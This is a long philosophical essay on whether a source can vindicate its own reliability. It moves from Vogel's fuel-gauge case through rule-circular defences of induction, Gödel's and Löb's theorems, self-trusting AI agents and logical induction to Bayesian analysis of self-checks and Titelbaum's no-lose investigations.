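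One of Wright's examples makes the second objection harder to dismiss. Someone tells him that a pen holds fewer than thirty sheep. The sheep keep moving, but he counts them as well as he can and gets twenty-eight. He might reasonably think that, although he wouldn't have trusted this count by itself, it strengthens his case now that it agrees with what he was told. An argument can therefore strengthen a justification that it couldn't have provided by itself. The count adds support because he might have got thirty-five, which would have given him reason to doubt his informant or his counting. Roxanne, however, has no second source that could disagree with the first.

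Reliabilists can't easily adopt Wright's diagnosis. As Wright points out, valid deduction from known premises is about as reliable as a way of forming true beliefs can be. So on a simple reliabilist view, the zoo visitor who knows by looking that the animal is a zebra can come to know by deduction that it isn't a disguised mule. If that seems wrong, reliabilism has a problem that doesn't depend on the Roxanne case.

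Altschul offers a variant that keeps the child's knowledge. Following the philosopher Tyler Burge, he reserves "justification" for beliefs that a person infers from reasons she can reach by reflection. He says that perceptual beliefs have a more primitive standing, which he also calls entitlement. The child is entitled to believe that there is a red cube, but this standing doesn't extend to the conclusion that her experience was accurate, so she can't begin a list of successes. This gives Altschul both of the verdicts he wanted, but like Wright, he still has to explain where she could get a justification for that conclusion.

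### Beliefs that would survive being false

Dretske and Robert Nozick proposed a condition on knowledge, called sensitivity, that explains why Roxanne's check fails without mentioning circularity. A person knows something only if she wouldn't believe it if it were false. If the gauge had been stuck, Roxanne would have recorded the same sort of successes and reached the same conclusion, so she doesn't know that it is reliable. Checking it with a dipstick would have revealed a stuck gauge, so that check satisfies the condition. The condition also allows that the child knows there is a cube, because she wouldn't have believed there was one if it hadn't been there.

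This diagnosis fits the intuition about self-checking more neatly than any other. But the condition also rules out things that people plainly know, as Vogel objected in 1987, before he devised the Roxanne case. A man who leaves a bowl of ice in the August sun and goes to work knows by evening that it has melted. If it somehow hadn't, he would still believe that it had, so his belief fails the condition.

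The condition also conflicts with closure. If the animal in the zoo weren't a zebra, it would probably be a giraffe or a camel, and the visitor wouldn't take it for a zebra, so her belief that it is a zebra meets the condition. But if it were a disguised mule, she would still believe that it wasn't, so her belief that it isn't a disguised mule fails the condition. She therefore knows that it is a zebra without knowing that it isn't a disguised mule, which few philosophers can accept. Cohen made this a little less damaging by showing that closure has strange consequences too and can make knowledge too easy to acquire.

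Barnett gives a good argument against trusting Roxanne's first reading but rejecting a later step in her reasoning. Suppose she is justified in believing on the first day that the tank is full. She can also see that the needle points to "full", and that if both are true, the reading was correct. It would be very odd for her to believe both but keep an open mind about whether the reading was correct.

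The same goes for each of the ten days. Each belief carries a small risk of error, and such risks can add up, but ten is too few for that to matter much. A reliable gauge, say one that is right 99.9% of the time, has about a 99% chance of making no mistakes in ten days. A gauge that picked one of five readings at random would be right ten times in a row about once in ten million tries. So if Roxanne is justified in thinking that the gauge made no mistakes, she can't sensibly stay undecided about whether it is reliable.

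Barnett concludes that nobody can plausibly approve of her beliefs about the fuel but disapprove of her belief about the gauge. One either accepts the whole procedure, as Van Cleve was willing to do, or rejects it at the first step.

### Roxanne and Raymond

Barnett rejects Roxanne's reasoning at the first step. He thinks she wasn't justified in believing that the tank was full, because she had no reason to think that the gauge was reliable. In his view, one shouldn't trust such a source about anything, including its own reliability.

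Barnett supports this with a second character, Raymond, who is visiting the island of knights, knaves and fools. Raymond asks a stranger if the stranger is a knight, and believes him when he says yes. Roxanne had to compile a record because a fuel gauge gives readings only about fuel, whereas the stranger can vouch for himself. But Raymond would have been just as wrong to believe the stranger about tomorrow's weather. If Barnett is right, the mistake in both stories is ordinary gullibility rather than circularity.

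The two cases differ in one way that might matter. Roxanne's procedure was bound to favour her gauge, whereas the stranger might have said no if he was a fool. Keith DeRose used this point in 1992 to defend Descartes, who had relied on reason to vindicate reason. DeRose thought that because reason could have undermined itself, the fact that it didn't counts for something. Barnett replies that Descartes was worried about a faculty that a demon had made systematically wrong, as well as one that answers at random. A systematically wrong faculty would vouch for itself, just as a knave does. A stranger's "yes" can still be some evidence if knaves are rare enough, and how much depends on the probabilities.

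Charles is a harder case for Barnett. Charles knows from the start that his barometer is reliable, and wants to know whether it is perfect. Each day he reads it and becomes completely certain that the pressure is what it indicates. After a hundred days he has a hundred successes and no failures, and he concludes that the barometer is perfect. He has made Roxanne's mistake, but without trusting a questionable source. Barnett therefore strengthens his rule to say that nobody should be more confident in a reading than they had reason to be, beforehand, that it would be correct. If Charles thinks it equally likely that the barometer is right 95% or 100% of the time, he should be 97.5% sure of each reading, so he was wrong to be certain.

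The stronger rule handles Charles's case, but applying it to the senses would bring back the sceptical half of Cohen's dilemma. Barnett suggests that the rule doesn't apply to the senses. People simply see and reason, rather than consulting their sight and reasoning as they would a gauge or a stranger. Perhaps they may rely on these faculties without first having grounds to think them reliable. If so, Barnett sees no further objection to using the faculties to check themselves, because he doesn't think circularity is the problem.

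This fits what most people think about Roxanne and the child, but Barnett only sketches it, and it is hard to say where a person's own faculties end. A woman who has worn a hearing aid since infancy just hears with it and doesn't consult it, but an engineer would treat it as an instrument and want it tested like any other.

### The exchange over Bergmann's book

The dispute continues. According to Ballantyne's *Introduction to a Symposium on Radical Skepticism and Epistemic Intuition*, philosophers met in Arizona on 7 December 2024 to discuss Bergmann's 2021 book *Radical Skepticism and Epistemic Intuition*. In *Précis of Radical Skepticism and Epistemic Intuition* (2025), Bergmann explains that he relies openly on epistemic intuitions, which are impressions that a particular belief is justified or that justification requires a certain thing. He thinks sceptics rely on them too, because the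 general principles in their arguments seem true. But it also seems true that people are justified in believing what they see and remember, and Bergmann gives more weight to intuitions of this kind than to those supporting the sceptics' principles.

In *Intuitionist Anti-Skepticism, Evidence, and Disagreement*, Smith illustrates the attraction of this with a couple called Jack and Jill. After seeing a disorienting film, Jack can't shake the thought that he might be living in a simulated world. Jill can't produce any test that would convince him otherwise, but she still believes that he isn't. She seems more rational than Jack.

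Another commentator, Matthias Steup, thinks Bergmann makes knowledge too easy. Steup thinks an argument like "the table is red, so it isn't a white table under red light" can never justify its conclusion. In his reply, Bergmann says it occasionally can, but only for someone in an unusual position, who is justified in many ordinary beliefs, has never wondered whether they were reliably formed, and now sees for the first time what they imply. Most people reject the red-light story without any argument. Bergmann thinks this explains both why Steup finds the argument bad and why he is mistaken.

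Steup holds that perception justifies beliefs only if one has evidence that perception is reliable, and that one has such evidence only if perception justifies beliefs. He denies that this circle is vicious, because a person could gain perceptual justification and evidence of reliability at the same moment. Two things can depend on each other and both exist, as clownfish and sea anemones do.

Bergmann answers that this is like pulling oneself into existence "out of the swamp of nothingness". Arriving together doesn't help if each of two things has to get its existence from the other. The fish and the anemones came to depend on each other only because they had ancestors. Each generation depended on slightly different creatures that already existed, so no two things ever had to create each other.

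Bergmann suggests how Steup might repair his view. Perception could give a little justification at first, without any evidence that it is reliable. People could use that to gather a little evidence of its reliability, which would make their later perceptual beliefs better justified, and they could repeat the process. Steup would have to give up his claim that justification always requires such evidence. But as it stands, Roxanne could use the same procedure. She could trust her gauge slightly on the first day, count the match as slight evidence, trust it more on the second, and be sure of it by the tenth. Going gradually doesn't help her because every check is bound to succeed. The procedure needs readings that could conflict with something, as sight can conflict with touch when a stick looks bent in water.

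### Where intuition runs out

Roxanne's case shows that a check can be worthless even when every step in it is reliable. Her gauge, eyesight and logic were all good, yet she had no more reason to trust the gauge than when she began. An outsider who knew all this could say that her conclusion was true, but she couldn't have told her situation from that of a driver with a broken gauge.

The case can't show which diagnosis is correct, because nearly all of them were designed to count her reasoning as bad. The diagnoses differ on the child's eyes, Charles's barometer and the red table, but philosophers' intuitions about some of these cases are weak or conflicting. Bondy, who thinks that epistemically circular arguments are always bad, grants that intuition is only a place to start. He thinks that once somebody denies the intuition, or argues that it is mistaken, the critic of circular arguments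 needs an argument too.

Bondy's own argument starts from the same point as Alston's worry about crystal balls, that many unreliable sources could support themselves with circular arguments. Someone who believes that a source is reliable because of such an argument therefore has a strong reason to doubt that beliefs reached this way are usually true. Bondy holds that data can justify a belief only if it isn't unreasonable to think that the belief would be true in most similar situations where the data looked the same. He concludes that circular arguments never justify anything.

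This describes Roxanne's failure well, since her notebook looks the same as that of a driver with a bad gauge. It is less convincing about eyesight. Bondy's principle concerns situations where the data look the same, but his argument groups together all sources that could be defended in the same way. A crystal-gazer's data look nothing like those of someone with working eyes. A defender of the senses will say that in most situations similar to ours, people who see what we see have good eyesight, but Bondy will ask how the defender knows this.

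More intuitions won't settle this, because the parties also disagree about how far to trust them. Louis Doulas, another of Bergmann's commentators, worried that a philosopher who stands by his intuitions when intelligent colleagues have different ones has no way to correct his mistakes. Bergmann replies that he does learn from such disagreements. But his strongest intuitions are that he shouldn't worry that his evidence about scepticism is misleading, and he trusts them. He is using the source to check itself, as Raymond did. On his theory this is harmless as long as he neither doubts his intuitions nor ought to, but his critics think that perhaps he ought to doubt them.

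## Rules of reasoning used in their own defence

Bergmann relies on his intuitions when he decides how far to trust them, and people who defend a rule of inference often rely on that same rule. The classic example is induction, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Most people would say they trust induction because it has worked so far. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that this answer is itself an induction, since it goes from past successes to future ones. He didn't think deduction could help either, because predictions go beyond what has been observed, and the conclusion of a valid deduction never goes beyond its premises.

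### Induction and its mirror image

In the 1950s the philosopher Max Black argued that an inductive argument can support induction without assuming its conclusion. His premise is that an inductive rule has usually led from true premises to a true conclusion, and he concludes that it will do so next time. No premise states that the rule is reliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction*, Richard Braithwaite had distinguished premise-circular from rule-circular arguments in 1953. Premise-circular arguments are the ones Alston calls logically circular. A rule-circular argument uses a rule of inference to conclude that the same rule is sound.

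Using a rule differs from accepting a premise, as Lewis Carroll showed in an 1895 dialogue that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* retells. A tortoise accepts "p" and "if p, then q" but won't accept "q". Achilles persuades him to accept a further premise, that if both are true, then so is "q". The tortoise still won't accept "q", and more premises of the same kind don't help, because he would still have to be willing to infer "q" from them.

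Wesley Salmon, in *The Problem of Induction*, answered Black with an argument of the same form for counter-induction, the rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened.

| | Induction | Counter-induction |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Most As examined so far were B, so the next A will probably be B. | Most As examined so far were not B, so the next A will probably be B. |
| Record | Most past uses of induction succeeded. | Most past uses of counter-induction failed. |
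| Conclusion | The next use of induction will probably succeed. | The next use of counter-induction will probably succeed. |

Whenever one rule succeeds the other fails, so the inductivist's record of successes and the counter-inductivist's record of failures describe the same past. Each argument follows its own rule correctly, yet the rules contradict each other about every new case. Bread has nourished people so far, so the inductivist expects the next loaf to nourish him and the counter-inductivist expects that it won't.

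Black's argument is better than Roxanne's notebook because nobody needs induction to find out whether yesterday's prediction came true, whereas she recorded her successes by trusting the gauge. Black's record could also have been bad, and then by his own rule he would have had to expect another failure. But the counter-inductivist can say all this too. He also gets his record by observation, and if his rule had usually succeeded, he would have had to predict that it would now fail. Both rules support themselves in a regular world and condemn themselves in a world where the past is usually misleading. So an argument can have a real chance of failing and still not help anyone choose between a good rule and a terrible one.

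Black would have dismissed the mirror argument because people have independent reasons to reject counter-induction. He also claimed less for his own argument than Salmon's reply might suggest. Black thought that induction as a whole needs no justification, and that someone who condemns all inductive arguments will naturally condemn his. But inductive support comes in degrees, so a person who already thinks a rule fairly good might study its record and find it better or worse than she had thought. Salmon didn't dispute that this could happen once a rule had some initial support, but he doubted that Black had shown where that support comes from.

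The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that people may rely on the rules they already use unless they have specific reasons to doubt them. They have plenty of reasons to doubt counter-induction, which has usually led to false conclusions. This policy is sensible, but only an inductivist thinks that a bad record counts against a rule, and a counter-inductivist would count it in the rule's favour. The philosopher David Papineau accepted this in 1992 and said that the inductive argument is "not supposed to do very much". He meant it as a check that our beliefs about induction are consistent with our use of it.

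### Who may use a rule-circular argument

James Van Cleve had claimed more for such arguments in 1984. On his view, if induction is in fact reliable, someone who justifiably believes that it has worked in the past can use it to reach a justified belief that it will go on working. She doesn't first need to know, or even justifiably believe, that it is reliable. His view separates the two arguments in the table, because counter-induction isn't reliable and so justifies nothing. But the difference depends entirely on whether each rule is in fact reliable, which the two reasoners couldn't discover by inspecting their own arguments.

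The philosopher Roger White has proposed a principle that counts against this reply. As *Some Questions About the Problem of the Problem of Induction* (2015) states it, a person who considers whether her method is reliable, and isn't justified in believing that it is, isn't justified in the beliefs she forms by using it. If White is right, Van Cleve's reply works for people who have never wondered whether induction is reliable, but not for people who construct an argument for induction, because they have already considered the question.

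Paul Boghossian, in *Blind Reasoning*, sought a middle position between views like Van Cleve's and the demand that people always be able to defend their rules before using them. He needed a condition that would let people use ordinary logic in its own defence but exclude "tonk", a word that the logician Arthur Prior invented in 1960. One rule for tonk lets people infer "A tonk B" from A, and the other lets them infer B from "A tonk B". Together, the rules let people infer any statement from any other, such as "the moon is made of cheese" from "snow is white".

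A person who reasons with tonk can still defend its first rule. Suppose A is true. By the rule, (A is true) tonk (B is true). That is what it means for "A tonk B" to be true. So whenever A is true, "A tonk B" is true, and the rule never leads from truth to falsehood. Logicians defend the rules for "and" and "if" in much the same way.

Boghossian answers that people may use a rule in its own defence only if following it is part of understanding one of the words involved. Someone who would never infer "q" from "p" and "if p, then q" doesn't understand "if". The rules for tonk give it no meaning, because no way of assigning truth and falsehood to "A tonk B" makes both rules lead only from truths to truths. Boghossian later had to tighten the condition, since a word can have a meaning that includes a bad inference. Michael Dummett's example was "Boche", a term of abuse whose users infer "he is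 cruel" from "he is German".

Like Boghossian, Dummett and Michael Friedman accept some rule-circular arguments. *Knowledge of Validity* says that defenders use these arguments to explain how people who already reason this way can be justified in believing that their rules are valid, not to argue against a sceptic. The explanation works better for "if" than for induction, because a counter-inductivist predicts badly but still seems to understand every word that other people use.

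### Methods that rate themselves best

Perhaps good methods do better than bad ones when each is used to evaluate itself. In *Immodest Inductive Methods* (1971), David Lewis considered methods that fix how strongly a person should believe a hypothesis on given evidence. Such a method can be used to estimate anything uncertain, including its own accuracy and that of its rivals. Lewis called a method immodest if, by its own estimates, no rival is more accurate.

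He argued that nobody should settle for a method that fails this test, because trust in such a method isn't stable. If a consumer magazine that reviews other magazines advises its readers to buy a competitor instead, a reader who trusts it will follow the advice and stop reading it. But passing the test proves little, because a crystal-gazer like Alston's can pass it too.

How much the test helps therefore depends on how many methods pass. Lewis tried it on a family of methods that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had described. Suppose things come in $k$ kinds, and a person has examined $s$ of them and found $s_i$ of kind $i$. Carnap's methods give the probability that the next one is of kind $i$ as

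$$\frac{s_i+\lambda/k}{s+\lambda}.$$

It is as if she had added $\lambda$ imaginary observations, spread evenly over the kinds. A large $\lambda$ makes her slow to learn. If there are two kinds and she has seen only one ball, which was white, $\lambda=2$ gives a probability of 2/3 that the next ball is white, whereas $\lambda=0$ makes her certain of it.

Lewis measured accuracy by squared error, as Carnap had, and derived that on any given evidence exactly one value of $\lambda$ is immodest, which seemed to completely solve the problem of choosing a method. But when the person has seen nothing yet, or only things of one kind, that value is $\lambda=0$, which means being certain after one ball. Lewis thought this plainly unreasonable. He kept the requirement of immodesty and blamed the measure of accuracy.

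The uniqueness result soon fell. Lewis's calculation took account of errors in circumstances that the evidence had already ruled out, and once these are left aside, every one of Carnap's methods is immodest on any evidence. A short calculation shows why this kind of self-approval is so common. Suppose someone gives a statement probability $p$ and considers a forecaster who announces $q$. By her own lights, the expected squared error of the announcement is

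$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2,$$

which is smallest when $q=p$. Whatever her probability is, she expects every other number to do worse.

Rules of reasoning that conflict can each support themselves. In *Where Recursive Justification Hits Bottom* (2008), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines two observers who see nine balls drawn from an urn, three red and six white. One thought beforehand that any proportion of red was equally likely, and now gives red a 4/11 chance on the next draw. The other was sure that the urn started with ten balls of each colour, so he gives red 7/11. Each calculates an expected squared error of about 0.23 for his own forecast and 0.31 for the other's. Repeating the calculation won't show them who is right; for that, they have to find out how the urn was filled.

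### Examining a mind with itself

Yudkowsky admits that his reasoning is circular. He expects the future to resemble the past because this expectation has usually served him well. He thinks people should treat whether to trust induction, or Occam's razor (the preference for the simplest theory that fits the facts), like any other question. For the razor, they should ask how well it has worked and whether the universe looks like one in which it would work. They should answer using everything they know, including induction and the razor, because they have nothing better.

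He gives several reasons why this isn't simply circular. Like Neurath's sailors, people who reason this way will replace any part, even a principle of reasoning, that fails by their present standards. The notion of simplicity has changed in this way. To most people, "Thor is angry" sounds like a simpler explanation of lightning than a set of differential equations. But in the companion essay *My Kind of Reflection* (Read the Sequences), Yudkowsky explains that people who had learned more about how the universe works came to count the equations as simpler, and tried to build this into a mathematical version of Occam's razor.

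He also asks how a belief could have come to be true. Suppose a sheet of paper bears two sentences, "everything on this sheet is true" and "a helium atom has a mass of 20 grams". The sheet supports itself, but nothing about helium influenced what someone wrote there. If trusting such a sheet worked, people could learn about the universe in a room with the blinds drawn. Eyes and brains, however, have a long history of contact with the world. This is his best point, because it directs attention to where the information came from, which the form of an argument doesn't reveal.

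A reader commented at Overcoming Bias that Yudkowsky allows people to use induction to argue that induction works, but not to use "induction works" as a premise in that argument. This is Braithwaite's distinction, and it also permits the argument of Salmon's counter-inductivist. Yudkowsky concedes in the companion essay that he hasn't formally worked out the difference between his loops and circular logic.

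He raises the hardest objection himself, which is that many possible minds could examine themselves, find everything in order and be wrong. Some of them would think that the more often something has happened, the less likely it is to happen again. One reply in the same discussion gives a formula for such a mind, though several readers doubted that anyone could describe one coherently. After $R$ red balls and $W$ white ones, the mind gives red a probability of $(W+1)/(R+W+2)$ on the next draw. After nine sunrises and no failures, it would put the chance of a tenth at 1 in 11. If someone asked why it kept using a rule that had never worked, it could cite those failures as evidence that the rule would work next time.

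Yudkowsky replies that human minds aren't a random selection of possible minds, because natural selection would have eliminated creatures that reasoned like that. This is a good reason for someone who accepts biology. But biologists learned about natural selection by induction, and the strange mind wouldn't take evolution's record as a guide to anything. Yudkowsky doesn't expect to persuade it. He says he wants to get as near to the truth as he can, and he agrees with the critics of coherentism that consistency is no special mark of truth.

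### What a theory can prove about itself

Yudkowsky came to these questions by asking how an AI might rewrite the part of its program that does the reasoning. Logicians have exact results about how far a program that reasons by formal proof can prove its own reasoning reliable.

A formal theory consists of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving theorems. Peano arithmetic (PA) is the standard theory of the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel found a way to code formulas and proofs as numbers, so that some statements about numbers are also statements about what PA proves. One of them, Con(PA), is equivalent under this coding to the statement that PA has no proof that 0 = 1.

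Gödel's second incompleteness theorem (1931) states that if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency. The same holds for any consistent theory that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. Gödel constructed a sentence G that amounts to "PA has no proof of G". If PA proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. So if PA is consistent, it doesn't prove G. This reasoning can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA is consistent, then G". If PA also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which is impossible if PA is consistent.

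Reid dismissed a man's own word as evidence that he is honest. A proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that PA is consistent would be worth even less. An inconsistent theory proves every statement, including the statement that it is consistent, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Such a proof would therefore show that PA is inconsistent.

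People who rely on PA want more than consistency, since they want its theorems to be true. Write $\Box P$ for "PA proves P". For each statement P, they would like to have $\Box P \to P$, which means that if PA proves P, then P is true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that PA proves this only for statements P that it already proves. He used a sentence L that amounts to "if PA proves L, then P":

1. Suppose PA proves $\Box P \to P$.
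2. PA also proves that if it has a proof of L, it has a proof of P. (Given a proof of L, it can verify that the proof exists, and L then yields P.)
3. From these two, PA proves "if PA proves L, then P".
4. But that is L, so PA has proved L.
5. PA can verify that it has proved L, and by step 3 it proves P.

By Löb's theorem, PA can prove "if PA proves P, then P" only when PA already proves P, so the assurance adds nothing. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case in which P is "0 = 1", which makes Löb's result the more discouraging of the two.

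### Adding trust as an axiom

Mathematicians who believe that PA is consistent can add Con(PA) to its axioms. The stronger theory can't prove its own consistency either, but they can add that too. In 1939 Alan Turing studied what happens if they keep going. He started with $T_0$, which could be PA, and formed each new theory from the last:

$$T_{n+1}=T_n+\mathrm{Con}(T_n).$$

He then collected the axioms from all the finite steps into one theory, $T_\omega$, added the claim that this theory is consistent, and continued from there. In 1962 Solomon Feferman added a stronger claim at each step, roughly that whatever the previous theory proves is true.

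Turing's and Feferman's results seem to strongly support self-trust. Turing showed that if every number passes some test that a computer can run, then some version of his progression proves this just one step after $T_\omega$. Feferman showed that with his stronger additions, every true statement of arithmetic has a proof somewhere along a suitable path.

The qualifications "some version" and "suitable" matter because a mathematician who goes beyond the finite steps has to write down a description of all the theories so far, and the same theories have many descriptions. Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, gives a simplified example of what can go wrong. A program could print the axioms of PA one at a time, testing another even number before each. If it ever found one that isn't the sum of two primes, it would print "0 = 1" as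 a further axiom.

A program can print the axioms of PA while searching for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and add "0 = 1" to the list if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the program prints exactly the axioms of PA. If we then add an axiom saying that the printed theory is consistent, the conjecture follows at once, because a counterexample would make that theory inconsistent. But nobody has reason to accept the new axiom, described this way, unless they already have reason to believe the conjecture. Turing's own construction is subtler, but there too the choice of path encodes the answer.

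PA doesn't prove Con(PA), so even the legitimate first step of adding it relies on support from outside PA. Mathematicians accept Con(PA) because they think PA's axioms are true, and true axioms can't lead to "0 = 1". A false starting axiom stays in every later theory, because each theory keeps all the earlier axioms. Sometimes adding consistency claims exposes the mistake. If PA is consistent, so is the theory consisting of PA and the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". But adding the true claim that this theory is consistent produces a contradiction, because it implies that PA, which is part of the theory, is consistent too. Other false axioms never conflict with a claim of consistency, however many such claims the mathematician adds.

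### Trusting a successor

Each theory in Turing's progression contains a claim about an earlier theory, but an AI system that designs its own replacement needs to prove something about a later one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff (2013) described the resulting difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*.

Suppose an agent takes an action only after proving, in some theory $T$, that the action will serve its goal. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule and uses the same $T$. The agent can't work out everything the successor will do. It knows only that the successor will prove in $T$ that an action serves the goal before taking it. So before approving the successor, the agent wants to prove in $T$ that if $T$ proves an action serves the goal, the action does serve it. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for actions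 that it can already prove serve the goal. This doesn't cover the cases the agent hasn't worked out, which are the ones it wanted the successor to handle.

The agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory. If each theory includes the claim that the one below it is sound, an agent using the hundredth can trust a successor using the ninety-ninth. After a hundred replacements, though, the last agent can't approve a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid this decline, but said these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle. Iterated amplification also passes trust from one model to the next, though its developers don't require proof.

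Scott Garrabrant and colleagues got further in *Logical Induction* (2016) by giving up certainty. Their algorithm assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a separate program lists more and more theorems. They treat each probability as a price, so at 0.70 a trader can pay 70 cents for a ticket that is worth a dollar if the statement is true. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum.

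The researchers proved that an algorithm of this kind comes to trust its own future probabilities. On the supposition that it will give a statement a probability above 0.9 on some later day, it already gives that statement a probability of about 0.9 or more. This doesn't conflict with Löb's theorem, which concerns proof. The algorithm also grows more and more confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction below a given length, even if that length increases very quickly from day to day. But its probability that PA is consistent converges to a value below 1.

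These guarantees hold in the long run, and the researchers give no practical limit on how long that might be. The algorithm's self-trust is justified because its prices are tested against theorems it doesn't control. If it kept overpricing some recognisable class of statements, a trader could bet against them and profit as the program refuted each one. However, the program derives its theorems from axioms, and no trader can profit by betting against an axiom. If an axiom is false, the algorithm still becomes practically certain of it and predicts that its later prices will agree.

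## When a self-check raises a probability

Garrabrant's algorithm revises its probabilities as theorems arrive. Roxanne can revise hers as fuel readings arrive, and Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing a probability in the light of evidence, tells her exactly how much a self-check is worth. Let $R$ be the statement that her gauge is reliable, and $E$ whatever she has observed. Her odds on $R$ are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. The rule is

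$$\frac{P(R\mid E)}{P(\text{not }R\mid E)}=\frac{P(R)}{P(\text{not }R)}\times\frac{P(E\mid R)}{P(E\mid \text{not }R)}.$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. It compares the probability of $E$ if the gauge is reliable with the probability of $E$ if it isn't. If the two are equal, the ratio is 1 and the evidence doesn't change her odds, however much of it she collects.

In Vogel's story the ratio is 1, because Roxanne would have recorded ten matches whether the gauge worked or not. The needle positions don't help her either. In Titelbaum's version, her brother drives the car or adds fuel each day before she looks, so she knows in advance that the readings won't form a telling pattern. Titelbaum also shows that she could reach her conclusion from one reading, without induction. If she knows that the gauge is either always right or always wrong, a single "match" lets her deduce that it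 is always right. But by Bayes' rule, her odds that it is should be the same as before she looked.

### A test the needle could fail

Roxanne now also knows that for five days someone drives the car a little each day and nobody adds fuel, so the fuel level can't rise. The gauge has four marks. She considers three possibilities: it is reliable (probability 0.50), it points to a mark at random each day (0.25), or it is biased and always reads one mark too high (0.25). The gauge passes her test if its reading never goes up over the five days.

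A reliable gauge passes with probability 0.9, say, rather than 1, because parking on a slope occasionally pushes the needle up. A biased gauge also passes with probability 0.9, since adding the same amount to every reading doesn't change their order. Over five days, a random gauge with four marks is equally likely to produce any of $4^5=1024$ sequences. A sequence that never rises is determined by how many days the needle spends at each mark, and there are 56 ways to divide five days among four marks. So the random gauge passes with probability 56/1024, or about 0.055.

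If the gauge passes, she multiplies each starting probability by the corresponding chance of a pass, which gives 0.450, 0.014 and 0.225. She then divides each product by their total so that the results add up to 1.

| | Reliable | Random | Biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After ten "matches" in the notebook | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| After passing the five-day test | 0.653 | 0.020 | 0.327 |
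| After a dipstick also agrees | 0.967 | 0.008 | 0.025 |

The five-day test is a self-check, since every reading in it comes from the gauge, and passing it gives her a reason to trust the gauge more. But the gain comes entirely from nearly ruling out a random gauge. A reliable gauge was twice as probable as a biased one before the test, and it still is. If she repeated the test for a year and the gauge kept passing, the probability that it is reliable would approach 2/3 but never exceed it. Passing also makes her more confident that the gauge is biased, because a biased gauge was likely to pass too.

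On the sixth day she borrows a dipstick. It agrees with the gauge with probability 0.95 if the gauge is reliable, 0.25 if the gauge is random and 0.05 if the gauge is biased. If they agree, the probability that the gauge is reliable rises to about 0.97. If they disagree, it falls to 0.09, and bias becomes the most likely explanation, with probability 0.87.

The five-day test still helped. With the dipstick alone, she would have reached only 0.86, because a random gauge has a one in four chance of agreeing by luck. Five days of readings exclude that kind of luck much better than one dip does.

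She could also become more accurate if the gauge and the dipstick give different readings, because once she thinks the gauge reads one mark too high, she can subtract a mark.

The answer also depends on Roxanne's starting probabilities. Someone who thought bias was ten times as probable as reliability before the five-day test would still think so after it. Roxanne's other numbers depend on things she didn't learn from the gauge, such as that nobody added fuel and that a slope can disturb a needle.

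### Investigations that can only succeed

Before the five-day test begins, Roxanne can work out that the gauge has about a 69% chance of passing. A pass would raise the probability that it is reliable to 0.65, and a failure would lower it to 0.16. If she weights these two probabilities by the chances of passing and failing, she gets 0.50, which is where she started. The same is true of any test that someone evaluates by Bayes' rule. Nobody can expect a test to make them more confident on average, because if one possible result would raise a probability, another must lower it enough to balance the gain.

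Many theories of justification don't use probabilities, and some of them do allow such free gains. Titelbaum calls an inquiry that offers one a no-lose investigation, and his definition makes the complaint against Roxanne precise. Suppose that someone knows at one time that she will have investigated a claim by some specific later time. Her investigation is no-lose if it meets three conditions:

1. At the earlier time, she doesn't have justification for the claim.
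2. She knows then that she won't have justification for denying the claim at the later time.
3. She knows then that if the claim is true, she will have justification for it at the later time.

His example is a king of England who has heard that Giacomo, a visiting Italian jester, is a ladies' man. The king knows the rumour comes from an unreliable source, so he orders Giacomo to entertain the court with stories of his conquests. Giacomo must tell true stories if he is a ladies' man and invent convincing ones if he isn't. The penalty for disobeying is death, and some Italian nobles who know the truth are there to report it. Giacomo talks all evening about the hearts he has broken, and every story is in fact true.

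It would be absurd for the king to conclude that the rumour is true, since he ordered the evidence himself and would have heard much the same from an impostor. But suppose a theory says that hearing a true story of this kind justifies believing it. Then the king can believe that Giacomo wooed Lady Gwendolyn, Maid Jean and others, and deduce that Giacomo is a ladies' man. If the king knows that this theory is correct, he is conducting a no-lose investigation.

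Titelbaum illustrates how odd this would be. Suppose the king knows he will be called away before the stories begin. He also knows that an earl will later tell him there were plenty of them, and he can already predict the earl's words. The conversation gives him no new information. Yet if the king wants justified beliefs, he has a reason to seek it out, because it might give him justification for believing what had been only a rumour.

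The definition must not count legitimate inquiries as no-lose. A man who drills where there is in fact oil will certainly find it, but his investigation isn't no-lose, because he didn't know beforehand that he would. A mathematician who tests whole numbers one by one for a certain property can find an example but can never establish in this way that there is none. Her investigation isn't no-lose either, because there is no particular date by which she knows she would have found an example if one exists. Titelbaum also excludes cases in which people lose evidence they once had. Luke Skywalker may know that he will find out if there is good in his father and will be dead if there isn't, but his death would end the inquiry by removing all his justification.

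Titelbaum also uses the definition to answer an objection that Vogel raised in 2000. The process by which a person knows that she is conscious could never lead her to believe that she isn't, yet nobody considers it defective for that reason. Titelbaum replies that this process fails his first condition, because anyone who can know anything already has justification for believing that she is conscious.

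He then asks which theories rule out no-lose investigations. Sceptics rule them out if they think nobody ever has justification for anything. People who reject closure, the principle that anyone with justification for some premises also has justification for whatever follows from them, can rule them out too. They can say the king has justification for believing each story, but not for the conclusion he deduces. Wright's theory avoids the problem for basic faculties such as sight, because he holds that people are always entitled to trust these and so never meet the first condition.

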